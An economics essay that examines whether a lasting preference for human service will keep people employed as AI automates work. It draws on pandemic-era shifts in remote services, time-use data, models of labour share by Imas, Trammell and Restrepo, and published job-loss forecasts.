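Most services that moved online in 2020 have since become at least partly in-person again. But shoppers and taxi passengers, who had the most freedom to choose, now deal with people even less.

| Case and measure | Before | Pandemic peak | Latest | Who mostly chose | What else came with presence | Rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
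| Schools: pupils taught remotely | Very few | Most | A small minority | Governments, districts, parents | Childcare, meals, friends | Screen |
| Universities: students taking an online course | 36% | 73.4% | Nearly 54% | Students, colleges | Campus life | Screen |
| Medicine: remote share of Medicare outpatient visits | Very low | Over 40% | About 5% | Patients, doctors, insurers | Physical examination | Screen |
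| Mental health: remote share of Medicare claims | 2.1% | 54.4% | 42.9% (2021–23) | Therapists, patients | Very little | Screen |
| Paid work: days worked at home | 7.2% | Over 50% | About 26% | Employers, staff | Colleagues, training | Screen |
| Shopping: online share of retail sales | 11.2% | 16.3% | 17.1% (spring 2026) | Shoppers | Trying things on, taking them home | Mostly software |
| Restaurants: orders eaten elsewhere | Over half | No figure | Nearly three quarters | Diners | A table, a night out | Neither |
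| Tills: American cashiers | 3.6 million | No figure | 3.2 million | Retailers | A guard against theft | Machine |
| Helplines: call-centre jobs worldwide | No figure | Highest in December 2023 | 5.3% below that | Companies | Authority to fix problems | Machine |
| Taxis: Waymo's share of spending in its part of San Francisco | None | None | About a quarter (2025) | Passengers | Help with bags, conversation | Machine |
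| AI reading tutors: weekly use by children working alone | None | None | 2 to 5 minutes | Children | Encouragement, supervision | Machine |

Starbucks is missing because its customers never had the choice of a café run by machines.

For the cases with a pandemic peak, the share of the jump that has lasted is the latest figure minus the figure before the jump, divided by the peak minus the figure before the jump. This share is 116% for online shopping, which is now above its peak, 78% for remote mental health care, 48% for online courses and at most 44% for working from home. For Medicare outpatient visits overall, including mental health, it is at most about an eighth.

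### Five explanations

Some tasks require a person to be physically present. That explains why patients went back to the clinic for a sore knee but not for therapy, and why restaurants with tablets still employ waiters. It explains less well why older pupils returned to school, since a teacher on a screen can explain algebra, or why endocrinologists see most patients in person, since much of their work is discussing blood tests. The need for physical presence also protects jobs only until a machine can do the physical part, as has happened with some taxis after a century of human drivers.

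Attending in person often means being with other people as well as the provider, and their company may be part of the appeal. Students at Arizona State valued campus life nearly twice as much as having the lecturer in the room, and an employee may go in on Tuesdays because everyone else does. This could also explain why therapy patients stayed online, since they don't visit a therapist to meet other patients. But people don't visit a GP for that reason either, and they went back to their GPs. Offices also offer company, yet employees who have worked from home want more days at home than they get. Even where this explanation works, it gives little support to the objection to total automation, because classmates and fellow diners aren't paid to be there.

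Children need watching, which largely explains why schools reopened more completely than universities. It also fits the contrast between children who barely opened their reading tutor and adults who spent six hours with Therabot. The idea extends less naturally to self-checkout, where customers need watching. This explanation can't account for competent adults returning to the doctor, and it is wrong about therapy, since some patients at serious risk need more watching than almost anyone. Watching also doesn't have to be skilled work, and cameras can do some of it in a shop.

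Often someone other than the user decides whether people will be present. Governments require school, employers order staff back, and in October 2025 many clinics stopped offering remote visits because Medicare might not pay. But predicting the outcome requires knowing what the decision-maker wants. Klarna wanted a smaller wage bill, and Home Depot wanted its corporate staff in the building. In mental health care, sessions stayed online partly because therapists wanted to avoid rent and commutes. This explains little about shopping or taxis, where users decide for themselves.

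Finally, dealing with a provider in person can be inconvenient or embarrassing. Adult students avoid an evening commute, therapy patients avoid 40 trips a year, and students at Chinese universities avoid handing a courier their embarrassing purchases. This explanation covers more of the moves away from people than any of the others. It doesn't explain why helpline callers, who have no journey to make, still ask for a human. It also doesn't easily explain why rural patients, who have the longest trips to a therapist, use remote therapy less than city dwellers do, though worse internet connections may be the reason.

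With five explanations and eleven cases, it is easy to find an explanation for each case. The cost explanation is especially easy to apply, because one can nearly always think of a cost after people have stayed away. It would be more convincing if it predicted differences within a service, for instance that patients who see the same kind of doctor every week choose video more often than those who go once a year.

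### Therapy and taxis

Therapy is a hard case because it seems to depend heavily on a human relationship, yet it stayed online more than any other kind of medicine. Several of the explanations fit it, and we can't tell from the evidence how much each mattered.

Taxis are harder to explain. A self-driving car removes the need for a body, which explains why passengers could do without a driver but not why some paid extra to do so. Of the five explanations, only the drawbacks of human presence can account for the extra payment, since some passengers feel awkward or unsafe with a stranger. Even then, passengers may have paid partly for a newer, cleaner car.

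The same explanation therefore covers both hard cases, but it doesn't account for the main difference between them. Patients who switched to video therapy still see a human therapist, while passengers in driverless taxis have no human driver. A plausible reason is that patients are paying mostly for the therapist's attention, whereas a driver is supposed to pay attention to the road. If so, therapists have some protection from automation that drivers lack. But video therapy can't show how strong that protection is, because its patients were choosing between seeing a therapist in person and seeing one on a screen.

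### Time at home and time alone

Time-use diaries provide a check because they sample the whole population, including people who use none of these services. Interviewers for the American Time Use Survey phone several thousand people a year and ask each of them where they were and who was with them throughout the previous day. Sharkey (2024), in *Homebound*, found that American adults spent 99 minutes a day more at home in 2022 than in 2003, counting sleep. The rise began well before the pandemic. Among people aged 15 to 24, the increase since 2003 had reached 57 minutes by 2019 and 124 by 2022. Excluding sleep and grooming, time at home rose from 7.7 hours a day in 2003 to 9.1 in 2024, according to Sherwood News' *Americans are spending more time at home and alone*.

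Time alone has also gone up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that Americans spent 6.06 waking hours a day alone between May and December 2019, and 7.01 in the same months of 2020. The figure fell to 6.66 in 2024, then rose to 6.82 in 2025 (*Waking hours spent alone or with others, by selected characteristics*). That is about 46 minutes more than in 2019, or four fifths of the pandemic increase. The small rise since 2024 may not reflect a real change, because the government shutdown stopped the interviews for six weeks in autumn 2025.

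The survey counts respondents as alone when nobody they know is with them, so someone buying groceries by herself in a crowded supermarket is counted as alone, according to the technical note to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2021). The same presumably goes for a passenger with an Uber driver she has never met. Sharkey notes that a phone call to a friend also counts as time alone, and video therapy probably does too. The survey would therefore not show a machine replacing a cashier or a driver. It mostly measures time with family, friends and colleagues, which is only indirect evidence about demand for paid human service.

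Part of the increase is a side effect of remote work. In *Social Substitution?*, Cowan and Jones (2025) compared people in jobs that can be done from home with people in jobs that can't, before and after the pandemic. Averaged over the whole week, the first group's time working at home rose by 46 minutes a day more than the second group's. Their time alone rose by 32 minutes more, and their time with people from outside the household fell by 38. They made up almost none of the lost company outside work. These figures probably overstate the loss, because a respondent who had a one-hour meeting during a four-hour stretch at the office may have reported company for all four hours.

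However, remote work can't explain most of the change in the population as a whole. If half of workers have jobs they can do from home, as Timothy Lee's count suggests, and about three fifths of people over 15 work, the 32 minutes average out to roughly 10 of the 46 minutes a day per person (32 × 0.5 × 0.6). This estimate is crude, but *Homebound*, by the leisure consultancy White Hutchinson, also attributes less than half of the rise in time at home to remote work. Time at home rose by over an hour between 2019 and 2023, and working there accounts for no more than 25 minutes of that. Travel also fell, and Fortune's *The return-to-office battle is jeopardizing the new American Dream* (2025) reports that less commuting accounts for only about a quarter of the fall.

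Work plays a larger role in the British diary data. Among working-age adults, paid work was the biggest driver of the increase in time alone since the mid-2010s, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Solo working, not just screen time, has driven the surge in time* (2026), and working from home accounted for about two thirds of the rise in work done alone. Leaving out retired people makes work matter more. Older people in Britain spend less time alone than they did a decade ago, which counts against the idea that the whole population is losing its taste for company.

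Much of the rest comes from people doing the same things at home instead of elsewhere. Sharkey attributes about 71% of the extra time at home since 2003 to six activities that moved there: work, education, meals, exercise, worship and leisure away from a computer. By 2022 the share of education done at home had returned to its 2019 level, but the shares of meals, leisure and worship had not. *Going Nowhere Faster*, which uses 34,000 respondents to the same survey, found that 10 of 12 out-of-home activities had declined by 2021 and that six were still notably lower in 2023.

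Cheap entertainment is a likely cause too. Between 2015 and 2025, time spent on games and leisure computing rose from 25 to 37 minutes a day, while socialising fell from 41 to 35, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). Over 20 years, the decline in socialising is steepest among the young. *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026) reports that it fell from an hour a day to 35 minutes among people aged 15 to 24.

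Seeing friends takes planning, and the friends have to be free, so these people may be staying home without having chosen against human presence. That is possible even though nobody has stopped them from going out for several years and remote workers saved commuting time that they could have spent with friends. Sharkey also found that people were less happy doing things at home than doing the same kinds of things elsewhere. The happiness data are from 2010 to 2013 and don't prove that the location was the cause, but they fit the idea that people stay home in the evening because it is easy, even though they would enjoy going out more.

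Time alone also varies with income, but not in a consistent direction. Sherwood News reports that people in households earning under $35,000 spend about two hours a day more alone than those in the highest-income households. Among full-time workers, however, the best-paid quarter spent 7.70 waking hours alone in 2025, compared with 6.14 for the worst-paid quarter. The household figures include retired and unemployed people, some of whom can't afford to go out much, while the best-paid workers are the most likely to have jobs they can do from home, so people in either group may spend time alone without disliking company.

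So the extra time at home looks more like a side effect than a rejection of other people. It still counts somewhat against the strongest forms of the objection. If people readily gave up everyday company when staying in became easier, most of them probably wouldn't pay a large premium to be served by a cashier.

### Why the date of measurement matters

The share of the pandemic jump that has lasted depends heavily on when it is measured. For online shopping it was 59% in spring 2022, 96% on average in 2024 and 116% in spring 2026. An economist writing in 2022 could reasonably have listed retail among the activities that were returning to in-person form. Someone who adds online courses or working from home to that list now, because only 48% and 44% of their jumps have lasted, could be making the same mistake.

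Revisions change past figures too. In May 2026 the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) put the online share for the third quarter of 2025 at 15.8% before seasonal adjustment, but by November that figure was 16.5%. Christmas shopping had a larger effect, lifting the unadjusted share to 18.9% in the next quarter. The standard error on each quarterly share is about 0.3 points, so a change of 0.1 or 0.2 points between quarters is noise.

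In a lasting reversal, users would choose for themselves between the two options, knowing the price of each. The share going back to people should end up above what the earlier trend predicted, a test that the supposed return to shops failed. It should stay there for longer than retail's two and a half flat years, even as the alternative improves. New users should also choose people, since a patient who started therapy in 2024, for example, has no pre-pandemic habit to return to.

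Ordinary medicine comes closest to the lasting reversal the objection needs. The remote share of primary care visits has barely changed since mid-2023, although payment rules have interfered and patients may mainly want the examination. Returns from a machine to a person are much rarer. Booths removed most of its self-checkouts and Commonwealth Bank reversed its 45 job cuts, but in both cases the company, rather than its customers, made the decision. If the share of Uber passengers in Austin and Atlanta who ask for a human driver rose for several years while the driverless cars kept improving, that would be a lasting reversal.

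## Whether a taste for human service keeps people in paid work

A lasting preference for human service could keep many people in work, but it probably won't stop workers' share of income from falling. Even people who like human service may spend only a small part of their money on it. Economists who have modelled the question disagree mainly about how much better the machine-made alternatives will become.

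### How cheaper goods could create human jobs

Imas gives the most detailed argument that spending will move towards work done by people. Suppose AI makes manufactured goods, software and routine services much cheaper. People who still have an income can buy everything they bought before and have money left over. If they spend it on things people want more of as they get richer, such as restaurant meals and personal trainers, the businesses that supply those things will hire.

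When customers are paying partly for a human provider, automating the work makes the service less valuable. Such services therefore become more expensive relative to everything else and take up more of people's budgets. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease and usually see it as a problem, but Imas welcomes it here because the extra spending pays workers.

The historical model is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much of it, and workers moved into factories and later into services.

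Whether human service can provide work as factories and offices once did depends on its income elasticity, the percentage change in demand for something when income rises by 1%. Adam Ozimek, in the Economic Innovation Group essay, calls the human touch a "normal good", which means only that people buy more of it as they get richer. Imas needs the stronger claim that the elasticity is above one, because only then does human service take up a growing share of people's budgets as their incomes rise. If the elasticity were 0.5, a 10% rise in income would raise spending on human service by only 5%, and its share of the budget would shrink.

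Spending on services as a whole rises faster than income. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) estimates income elasticities of 0.37 for farm products, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services in the average American household. Services make up 61% of household spending in its data. If income rises by 10% and prices stay the same, spending on services rises by 12%. Their share then grows only to about 62% (61 × 1.12/1.10), but such small shifts add up over decades of growth.

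Comin and colleagues also used data from 39 countries since the Second World War to compare how much rising incomes and changing prices contributed to structural change, the movement of workers between sectors. Imas says that income effects account for over 75% of past structural change. That figure comes from the 2019 revision of a 2015 working paper by Comin and colleagues, and the 2020 version lowers it to 73%. Both percentages are shares of the changes within countries that the model predicts, not of all the changes that happened. By one of the paper's measures, the model accounts for only 29% of the variation over time in sectors' shares of employment. Timo Boppart, who used American data and a different model, found that incomes and prices mattered about equally. Income clearly matters, but Imas's claim overstates what the researchers showed.

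"Services" is also a much broader category than human service. It includes banks and phone companies as well as nurses, so its elasticity is weak evidence of how much more people will spend on having a person do something for them. The elasticity is also lower in rich countries, because services already take up most of the budget and have little room to grow. Using cross-country data, Comin and colleagues estimate it at 1.29 for Tanzania in 2000 and 1.04 for the Netherlands. Imas's relational sector is smaller, so it has more room to grow.

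Imas's evidence on the relational sector itself comes from the spending of rich households. In 2022 the highest-income fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the lowest-income fifth, and the ratio was larger for dining out, entertainment and education. Imas counts nearly 50 million American workers, about three in ten, in education, care, hospitality and similar sectors. But this count covers everyone in those sectors, including hospital billing clerks and dishwashers whom customers never meet, and nurses whose patients may mainly want competent treatment. The number of jobs that depend on a taste for human service must be smaller, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

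### When workers end up with nearly all the income

Philip Trammell's essay for Forethought has a simple example in which even a mild taste for human service eventually gives workers almost everything. Each person consumes K units of machine-made goods and L units of human service, and their utility (a measure of how well off they are) is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Machine goods can add as much as 10 points of utility, while human service can add at most 1, so people can live well without any human service.

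In a competitive market, prices are proportional to marginal utilities, the benefit from one more unit of each good. Otherwise people could make themselves better off by buying less of one and more of the other. The marginal utility is 10e^(−K) for machine goods and e^(−L) for human service. Multiplying each by the quantity consumed gives the relative amounts people spend, so the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, is

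L·e^(−L) / (L·e^(−L) + 10K·e^(−K)).

Machines can multiply, but each person has only so many hours to work, so L stays at 1 while K grows.

| Machine goods per head (K) | Spending on machine goods, 10K·e^(−K) | Spending on human service, e^(−1) | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 29% |
| 1 | 3.679 | 0.368 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.494 | 0.368 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.337 | 0.368 | 52% |
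| 10 | 0.005 | 0.368 | 99% |

Once people have plenty of machine goods, doubling the quantity cuts the value of an extra unit by more than half, so total spending on them falls. Human service never gets more plentiful, so it keeps its value.

The labour share falls from 29% to 9% before it rises. A falling labour share today therefore doesn't refute the argument, but this also makes the argument hard to test.

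Human service is a luxury in this example. When K is 5 and the average budget is 1, a unit of machine goods costs about 0.1 and a unit of human service about 0.5. Anyone with a budget below 0.38 buys no human service, while the very rich spend about five sixths of their money on it. Trammell points out that this cannot happen in standard growth models, which assume that rich and poor people divide their spending in the same proportions.

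### Other scarce goods and new inventions

Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero, because machines can't make natural beaches, minerals, historical artefacts or uncrowded flight paths plentiful either. If nine other goods were as scarce and as desirable as human service in the example, the labour share would approach 10%, not 100%, as machine goods multiplied. Mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP, slightly more than arts, entertainment and recreation combined (1.1%), and wages in those industries come to less than 0.6%.

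People may also never get enough of some machine-made goods. A country at war wants more weapons than its enemy, however many both sides already have. The same can be true of cybersecurity and advertising.

Trammell's argument from new inventions is stronger. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same model to predict that singers would one day earn nearly all income, because herders would get better at producing horses, cheese and yurts until everyone preferred another song to more of these goods. Yet people today spend only a tiny share of their money on songs, largely because inventors created goods such as cars and smartphones, which more of the old goods could not replace.

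To include invention, Trammell replaces the fixed 10 in the formula with a number N that rises as new machine-made goods appear:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Suppose K and N both start at 10 and L is still 1, so the labour share is 9%. If machine output grows tenfold, to K = 100, the new share depends on how much invention has happened in the meantime.

| N when K reaches 100 | Labour share |
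| --- | --- |
| 10 (no new goods) | 99% |
| 30 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |

New goods can keep the labour share from rising even if their number grows more slowly than output. If the number of goods, N, triples while output grows tenfold, the labour share stays at about 9%, and any faster invention lowers it. Advanced AI would presumably speed up invention as well as production.

This version of the model assumes that machines make all the new goods. People also invent new human services, and Imas notes that six in ten of today's jobs didn't exist in 1940. But the supply of these services is limited by the hours people can work, while the number of new machine-made goods can keep growing.

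Trammell compares human labour to the original Coca-Cola, which fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today. Plenty of people still like it, but other companies kept inventing drinks that some of them liked more. Nurses may be much harder to replace than a soft drink, but they have been hard to replace partly because no machine could do their work, and Trammell asks what happens when one can.

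### Fifty years of richer households and cheaper machines

American data since the 1950s show that spending has shifted towards products that take a lot of labour, while technology has pushed labour's share of income down. *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) links household spending to the labour used in making each product, including suppliers' labour. Richer households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive products. As the country got richer, this should have raised labour's share of income.

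In Hubmer's 2018 draft, rising incomes roughly offset the replacement of workers by equipment until the early 1980s. The price of equipment relative to consumer goods then began to fall by roughly 6% a year instead of 3%, and the labour share fell. It fell most for products whose makers relied heavily on equipment, as one would expect if machines were replacing workers.

Imas and Trammell both cite this research. Imas takes it as evidence that growth shifts spending towards labour even while technology lowers the labour share. Trammell concludes that the effect of technology can outweigh that of growth, and suspects that new uses for machines are the reason. Hubmer's model has a fixed list of products and doesn't test that explanation.

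The findings may be worse for workers than either reading suggests. Hubmer measures how much labour a product uses, not whether buyers want a person to supply it. A rich family may spend more on dentistry only because no machine can fill a tooth. If a machine could, some of the spending that now supports workers would go to the machine's owners.

### The shortage of time

Trammell also argues that people will run out of time for human service before they run out of money. An evening at a concert is an evening away from whatever else they could be doing, and machines may make the alternatives much better. To show this, Trammell uses another formula:

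u = (1 − L)N(1 − e^(−K)) + L.

Here L is the fraction of a person's time spent on a human service, and N is the quality of what machines offer. Spending all one's time on the human service (L = 1) gives a utility of 1, and spending none (L = 0) gives N(1 − e^(−K)). Once the second value is more than 1, nobody buys the human service, even if it is free. If N is 2, this happens when K passes 0.69.

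Losing customers who prefer a machine differs from being priced out, because cutting a worker's pay doesn't help if customers no longer want to spend time on the service. Passengers who prefer a Waymo might turn down even a free Uber, since either ride would take up the same 20 minutes.

The formula exaggerates how suddenly people would switch. Because it is linear in L, it implies that people go from spending all their time on human service to spending none as soon as machines pass the threshold. Most people like some variety and would probably still go to the occasional concert. The argument also applies better to entertainment than to care, so better entertainment threatens musicians more than nannies. A nanny or a cleaner gives the customer more free time, and a patient recovering in hospital isn't short of time.

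### What Imas and Trammell disagree about

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas says that Trammell is answering a different question, about what happens to the labour share in the very long run. Imas asks which sectors will gain spending and jobs in rich countries as AI makes ordinary goods cheap. Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, and claims only that it won't reach zero and that labour will remain "a substantial share" of the economy.

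In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell objected that the formal model behind it leaves out new goods, which a forecast of the labour share has to include. Trammell also rejected Imas's suggestion that the habits of billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food, show what everyone will want once they are rich. The rich have probably spent more on human work in every century. But nobody could predict the spending of an American with $40,000 in 2026 by studying someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income, because most of what the American buys didn't exist then.

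The comparison isn't entirely fair to Imas. A billionaire who hires a band could play a recording instead, an option a medieval lord who hired a minstrel didn't have. Today's rich do choose people over some machines, so their habits are evidence of a taste for human work, but weak evidence about a future with much better machines.

Trammell's estimate that people spend almost nothing on human performers also covers only a small part of the relational sector Imas describes. Teaching and nursing employ far more people than music does, and spending on them has grown greatly. Imas is right that the relational sector is already large if most of that spending is for a human's presence, but if most of it is for treatment and learning that only humans have been able to provide, it could shrink quickly. Many patients who returned to the clinic went for an examination, which supports the less hopeful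 view. Schoolchildren who ignored their AI tutor are better evidence for Imas, although the adults who helped them didn't need to be teachers.

Imas and Trammell may disagree less about the labour share than their conclusions suggest. Trammell allows that it could settle at a low level, say under 5%, or that a few star entertainers could keep it above zero. Imas doesn't say how large a "substantial" share is. A labour share of 4% would fit the claim that the share stays above zero, but few people would call it substantial.

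Imas also argues that craft work has declined since the Industrial Revolution because most households were too poor to pay extra for a handmade chair when a factory chair was good enough. Once basic goods are cheap enough, Imas expects spending to move back towards craftspeople. That is possible, but the argument needs to indicate how rich people have to be before it happens. Americans today are far richer than their great-grandparents and still buy most of their furniture from factories.

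### Musicians since 1900

Musicians are a good test because machines have competed with them for more than a century. As Ozimek notes, even bad bands still get paid to play in bars, so demand for live music isn't limited to stars.

The United States has a record number of musicians, but the number per head has fallen by nearly half since 1900. If musicians' average pay grew as fast as everyone else's, their share of national income also fell by nearly half, while Americans became several times richer. If live music had an income elasticity above one and nothing else had changed, one would expect that share to have risen.

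The main change was the arrival of recordings. In 1900 a café owner who wanted music had to hire a musician, whether or not customers cared about seeing a person play. Recordings eliminated the jobs that existed only because music required a musician. Demand from people who want a live performer may have grown faster than income since then, but the comparison with 1900 can't show this, because it combines the jobs lost to recordings with any growth in this demand.

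Music has survived as an occupation, but musicians are only about one in 800 American workers. If other jobs survived in the same way, there could be more nurses and teachers than ever and still not enough work for everyone else who wanted it.

### Jobs, wages and the labour share

The number of jobs, the level of wages and the labour share can move in different directions. Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 60 of it. Automation then raises national income to 1,000, of which workers receive 100. The labour share has fallen from 60% to 10%, but workers' total pay has risen by two thirds. If the same number of people are working, the average worker is much better off, though far poorer relative to the machines' owners.

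Total pay can also hide large differences between workers. If most of the 100 goes to a few thousand athletes and singers, a decent labour share does little for anyone else. Comin, Danieli and Mestieri, in *Income-Driven Labor Market Polarization*, find that rising incomes shift demand towards sectors that use a lot of low-skill and high-skill work. In their model, this shift accounts for 90% of the rise since 1980 in the share of American wages going to low-skill occupations, and 35% of the rise for high-skill ones. So even if Imas is right about where spending will go, many of the new jobs could be more like hotel cleaning than private tutoring.

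### Who would do the hiring

A preference for human service creates jobs only if the people who have it can pay. Workers can buy services from each other, since a barber's hourly wage will pay for roughly an hour of a gardener's time. But people who lose their jobs can't buy much, and the owners of machines may end up with most of the money.

An extension of Trammell's first example shows how much would then depend on the owners. Suppose K stays at 5 and L at 1 per head, and everyone works but only some people own machines. A worker who owns none earns about 0.52 and spends a little under a quarter of it on other people's services, so the owners have to buy the rest of those services.

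| Share of people who own the machines | Human service each owner buys, measured in full-time workers |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone, equally | 1 |
| One in ten | 8 |
| One in a hundred | 78 |

Most people would probably struggle to find a use for the full-time attention of 78 others. An owner might employ that many to run an estate or put on private concerts, but would soon run out of time to enjoy them. If each owner in the last row employed only 20 people, most of the workforce would have to find other buyers or accept much lower pay.

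A column in The Irish Times similarly argues, in response to Imas's forecast, that if a small group receives most of the gains from AI, large numbers of people could end up competing to please it. That would be much less pleasant than a world in which people all sell crafts to one another.

Imas has worried about a related problem, in which total demand collapses because owners already have everything they want and displaced workers have no money. The essay answers that people never get enough status and exclusivity, so the rich will always find something else to spend on. But they can compete for status without hiring many people. Trammell's examples include buying a sports team, a media company or more capital than one's rivals. Exclusivity also raised the value of AI-made art prints, though by less than it did for human-made ones.

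Ozimek would solve the problem by redistributing income. More people would use restaurants and personal trainers if they could afford them, and a wage subsidy could raise pay in low-paid jobs. This answers the economic difficulty fairly well, because a country with very productive machines could afford it. But the forecast then depends on politics, and one reader replied that Americans fiercely oppose even the modest redistribution they have now.

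### If computing power is too valuable to spend on waiters

People may keep some jobs even if nobody prefers human workers to machines. In Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), AI can do every kind of work, but computing power is limited at any time and society uses it where it is worth most. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality and live performance may be supplementary, since the economy could keep growing with the same number of waiters.

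Restrepo shows that machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, although people may continue to do some of it alongside them. Firms may leave some supplementary work to people because computing power is more valuable elsewhere. A hotel might employ a receptionist at $12 an hour because the computing power needed to replace her would cost $15 an hour. If her wage rose above $15, the hotel would replace her.

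A taste for human contact can raise that limit, but Restrepo doubts that it removes it. Restrepo asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best human ones, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. Restrepo also asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. In the model, customers' preference for people only makes replacing workers more expensive, because the machine needs more computing power to make up for not being human.

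That may be true of medicine but is less convincing for sport. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that computing power can't replace athletes, because people watch sport for human struggle and achievement. They also point out that people want different things as they get richer, such as more entertainment and education. Restrepo's assumptions rule out this shift in demand.

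The labour share goes to zero in Restrepo's model because computing power keeps growing while the number of people doesn't. By Restrepo's figures, a human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers about 10^21. If replacing a worker takes about as much computing power as a brain has, eight billion people are equivalent to between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27 operations a second. Computers would need about 99 times that much to push the labour share down to 1%, or between 8 million and 800 million times today's capacity.

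Computing capacity has grown about a millionfold since 1980, or tenfold every seven or eight years. At that pace, the labour share would reach 1% in 50 to 70 years. If customers' tastes made every worker ten times harder to replace, this would happen only seven or eight years later. The estimate is very rough, and Thompson and colleagues warn that improvements in chips have slowed. But it shows why a strong preference for human workers may only briefly delay their replacement if capacity keeps growing exponentially, unless, as with athletes, no amount of computing power can substitute for a person.

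Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. He argues that workers as a group could always set up a zone without AI and earn what they earned before AI, so their total pay can't fall below that level. But workers in such a zone would need land and energy, and might have to outbid the AI economy for them. Thompson and colleagues add that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, so workers could still lose as today's partly automated economy becomes fully automated.

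Imas and Restrepo both expect people to keep working in hotels and restaurants, but their explanations lead to different predictions about pay. If guests want a human host, pay should rise as guests get richer, even after a capable robot host becomes cheap. If hotels employ people only because computing power is expensive, pay can't rise above the cost of the robot, and will fall if that cost drops below what hotels now pay.

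## Which forecasts to discount, and by how much

Customers' preference for human service is a reason to lower a forecast of job loss only if the forecast leaves out that preference and covers work that customers care about having a person do. Many well-known forecasts don't meet both conditions. Some predict only what machines will be able to do, others already account for customers' reluctance, and the most alarming short-term ones concern office work that customers rarely see.

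### What machines could do

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that "about 47 percent of total US employment is at risk" from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. With help from machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, then trained a statistical model on those judgements to score 702 occupations. They left customers' preferences out of the scores. They counted persuading people and caring for them as obstacles to automation, but only because computers were bad at both.

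The model gave cashiers a 97% chance of automation and waiters 94%. Thirteen years later, most of those jobs still exist. Accounting for customers' preference for human service would probably have corrected only a small part of this error, since no cheap robot can yet clear tables in a crowded restaurant.

Later estimates differ mostly in their assumptions about the technology. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, reports that Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) studied the tasks within each job in 32 countries and found that 14% of jobs were highly automatable and another 32% had a risk of between 50% and 70%. Going from the earlier estimate of 47% to 14% is a cut of 70%, far more than the evidence on customers' tastes could justify.

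*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) estimated that around 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19% could have at least half affected. A task counted as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. This measures time saved, so a highly exposed worker might simply get more done. Raters also had instructions to treat tasks that need a lot of human interaction as unexposed, so subtracting something from the estimate for the human touch partly counts it twice.

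For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers evaluate AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. In spring 2024, models succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks that take a person about 90 minutes, and by the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded at more than 70%. If the trend continues, models will complete most text-based tasks "at minimally sufficient quality" 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. The evaluators judged the work, but nobody asked whether customers would accept it from a machine. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) covers preferences, but only those of 1,500 workers, which tell us little about what customers or patients want.

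### Jobs lost within a few years

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and he repeated the warning in January 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) notes that he also suggested AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. His forecast of job losses, as stated, makes no allowance for customers' preference for human service, but it hardly needs one. A bank's customers, for example, never meet the trainee who checks its spreadsheets. Receptionists and bank tellers are exceptions, but for most of these jobs that preference is a poor reason to doubt the forecast.

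There may be better reasons to discount a forecast. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that Peter McCrory, who leads Anthropic's economic research, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market in July 2026. But the headline is premature, since the five-year period in Amodei's forecast runs until 2030.

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* forecasts that 92 million jobs will disappear worldwide by 2030 and 170 million new ones will appear. It relies on a survey of more than 1,000 employers and includes the effects of ageing, trade and the move to green energy, so AI accounts for only part of the losses. Customers' preferences enter indirectly. A hotel chain that expects guests to insist on human staff will plan to keep those staff, and its survey answers will reflect that.

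*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths for the American economy to 2030 and attaches no probabilities to them. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the middle scenario, AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks and does 40% of the work on those, which comes to 12% of all tasks. Employment in cognitive occupations then falls by about 4%.

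The model assigns each piece of work to whichever is cheaper, a worker or a machine. It also assumes that AI won't affect manual and interpersonal occupations at all until 2030. But the cognitive occupations it treats as exposed include professional and sales jobs, and official statistics normally class teachers and nurses as professionals, so a good deal of work involving human contact is exposed too.

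One feature of the model has the same effect as a preference for human work. Korinek and colleagues treat a contract review by AI and one by a person as imperfect substitutes, so if AI's relative price falls by 10%, the relative amount of AI work that buyers want rises by only about 5%. They took this number from earlier research on how different kinds of work combine in production, not from customers' behaviour. The scenarios should be lowered further only if the 40% in the middle one doesn't already allow for clients who insist on a human lawyer. The scenarios also leave out very capable robots, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, so they are too low if such robots arrive by 2030.

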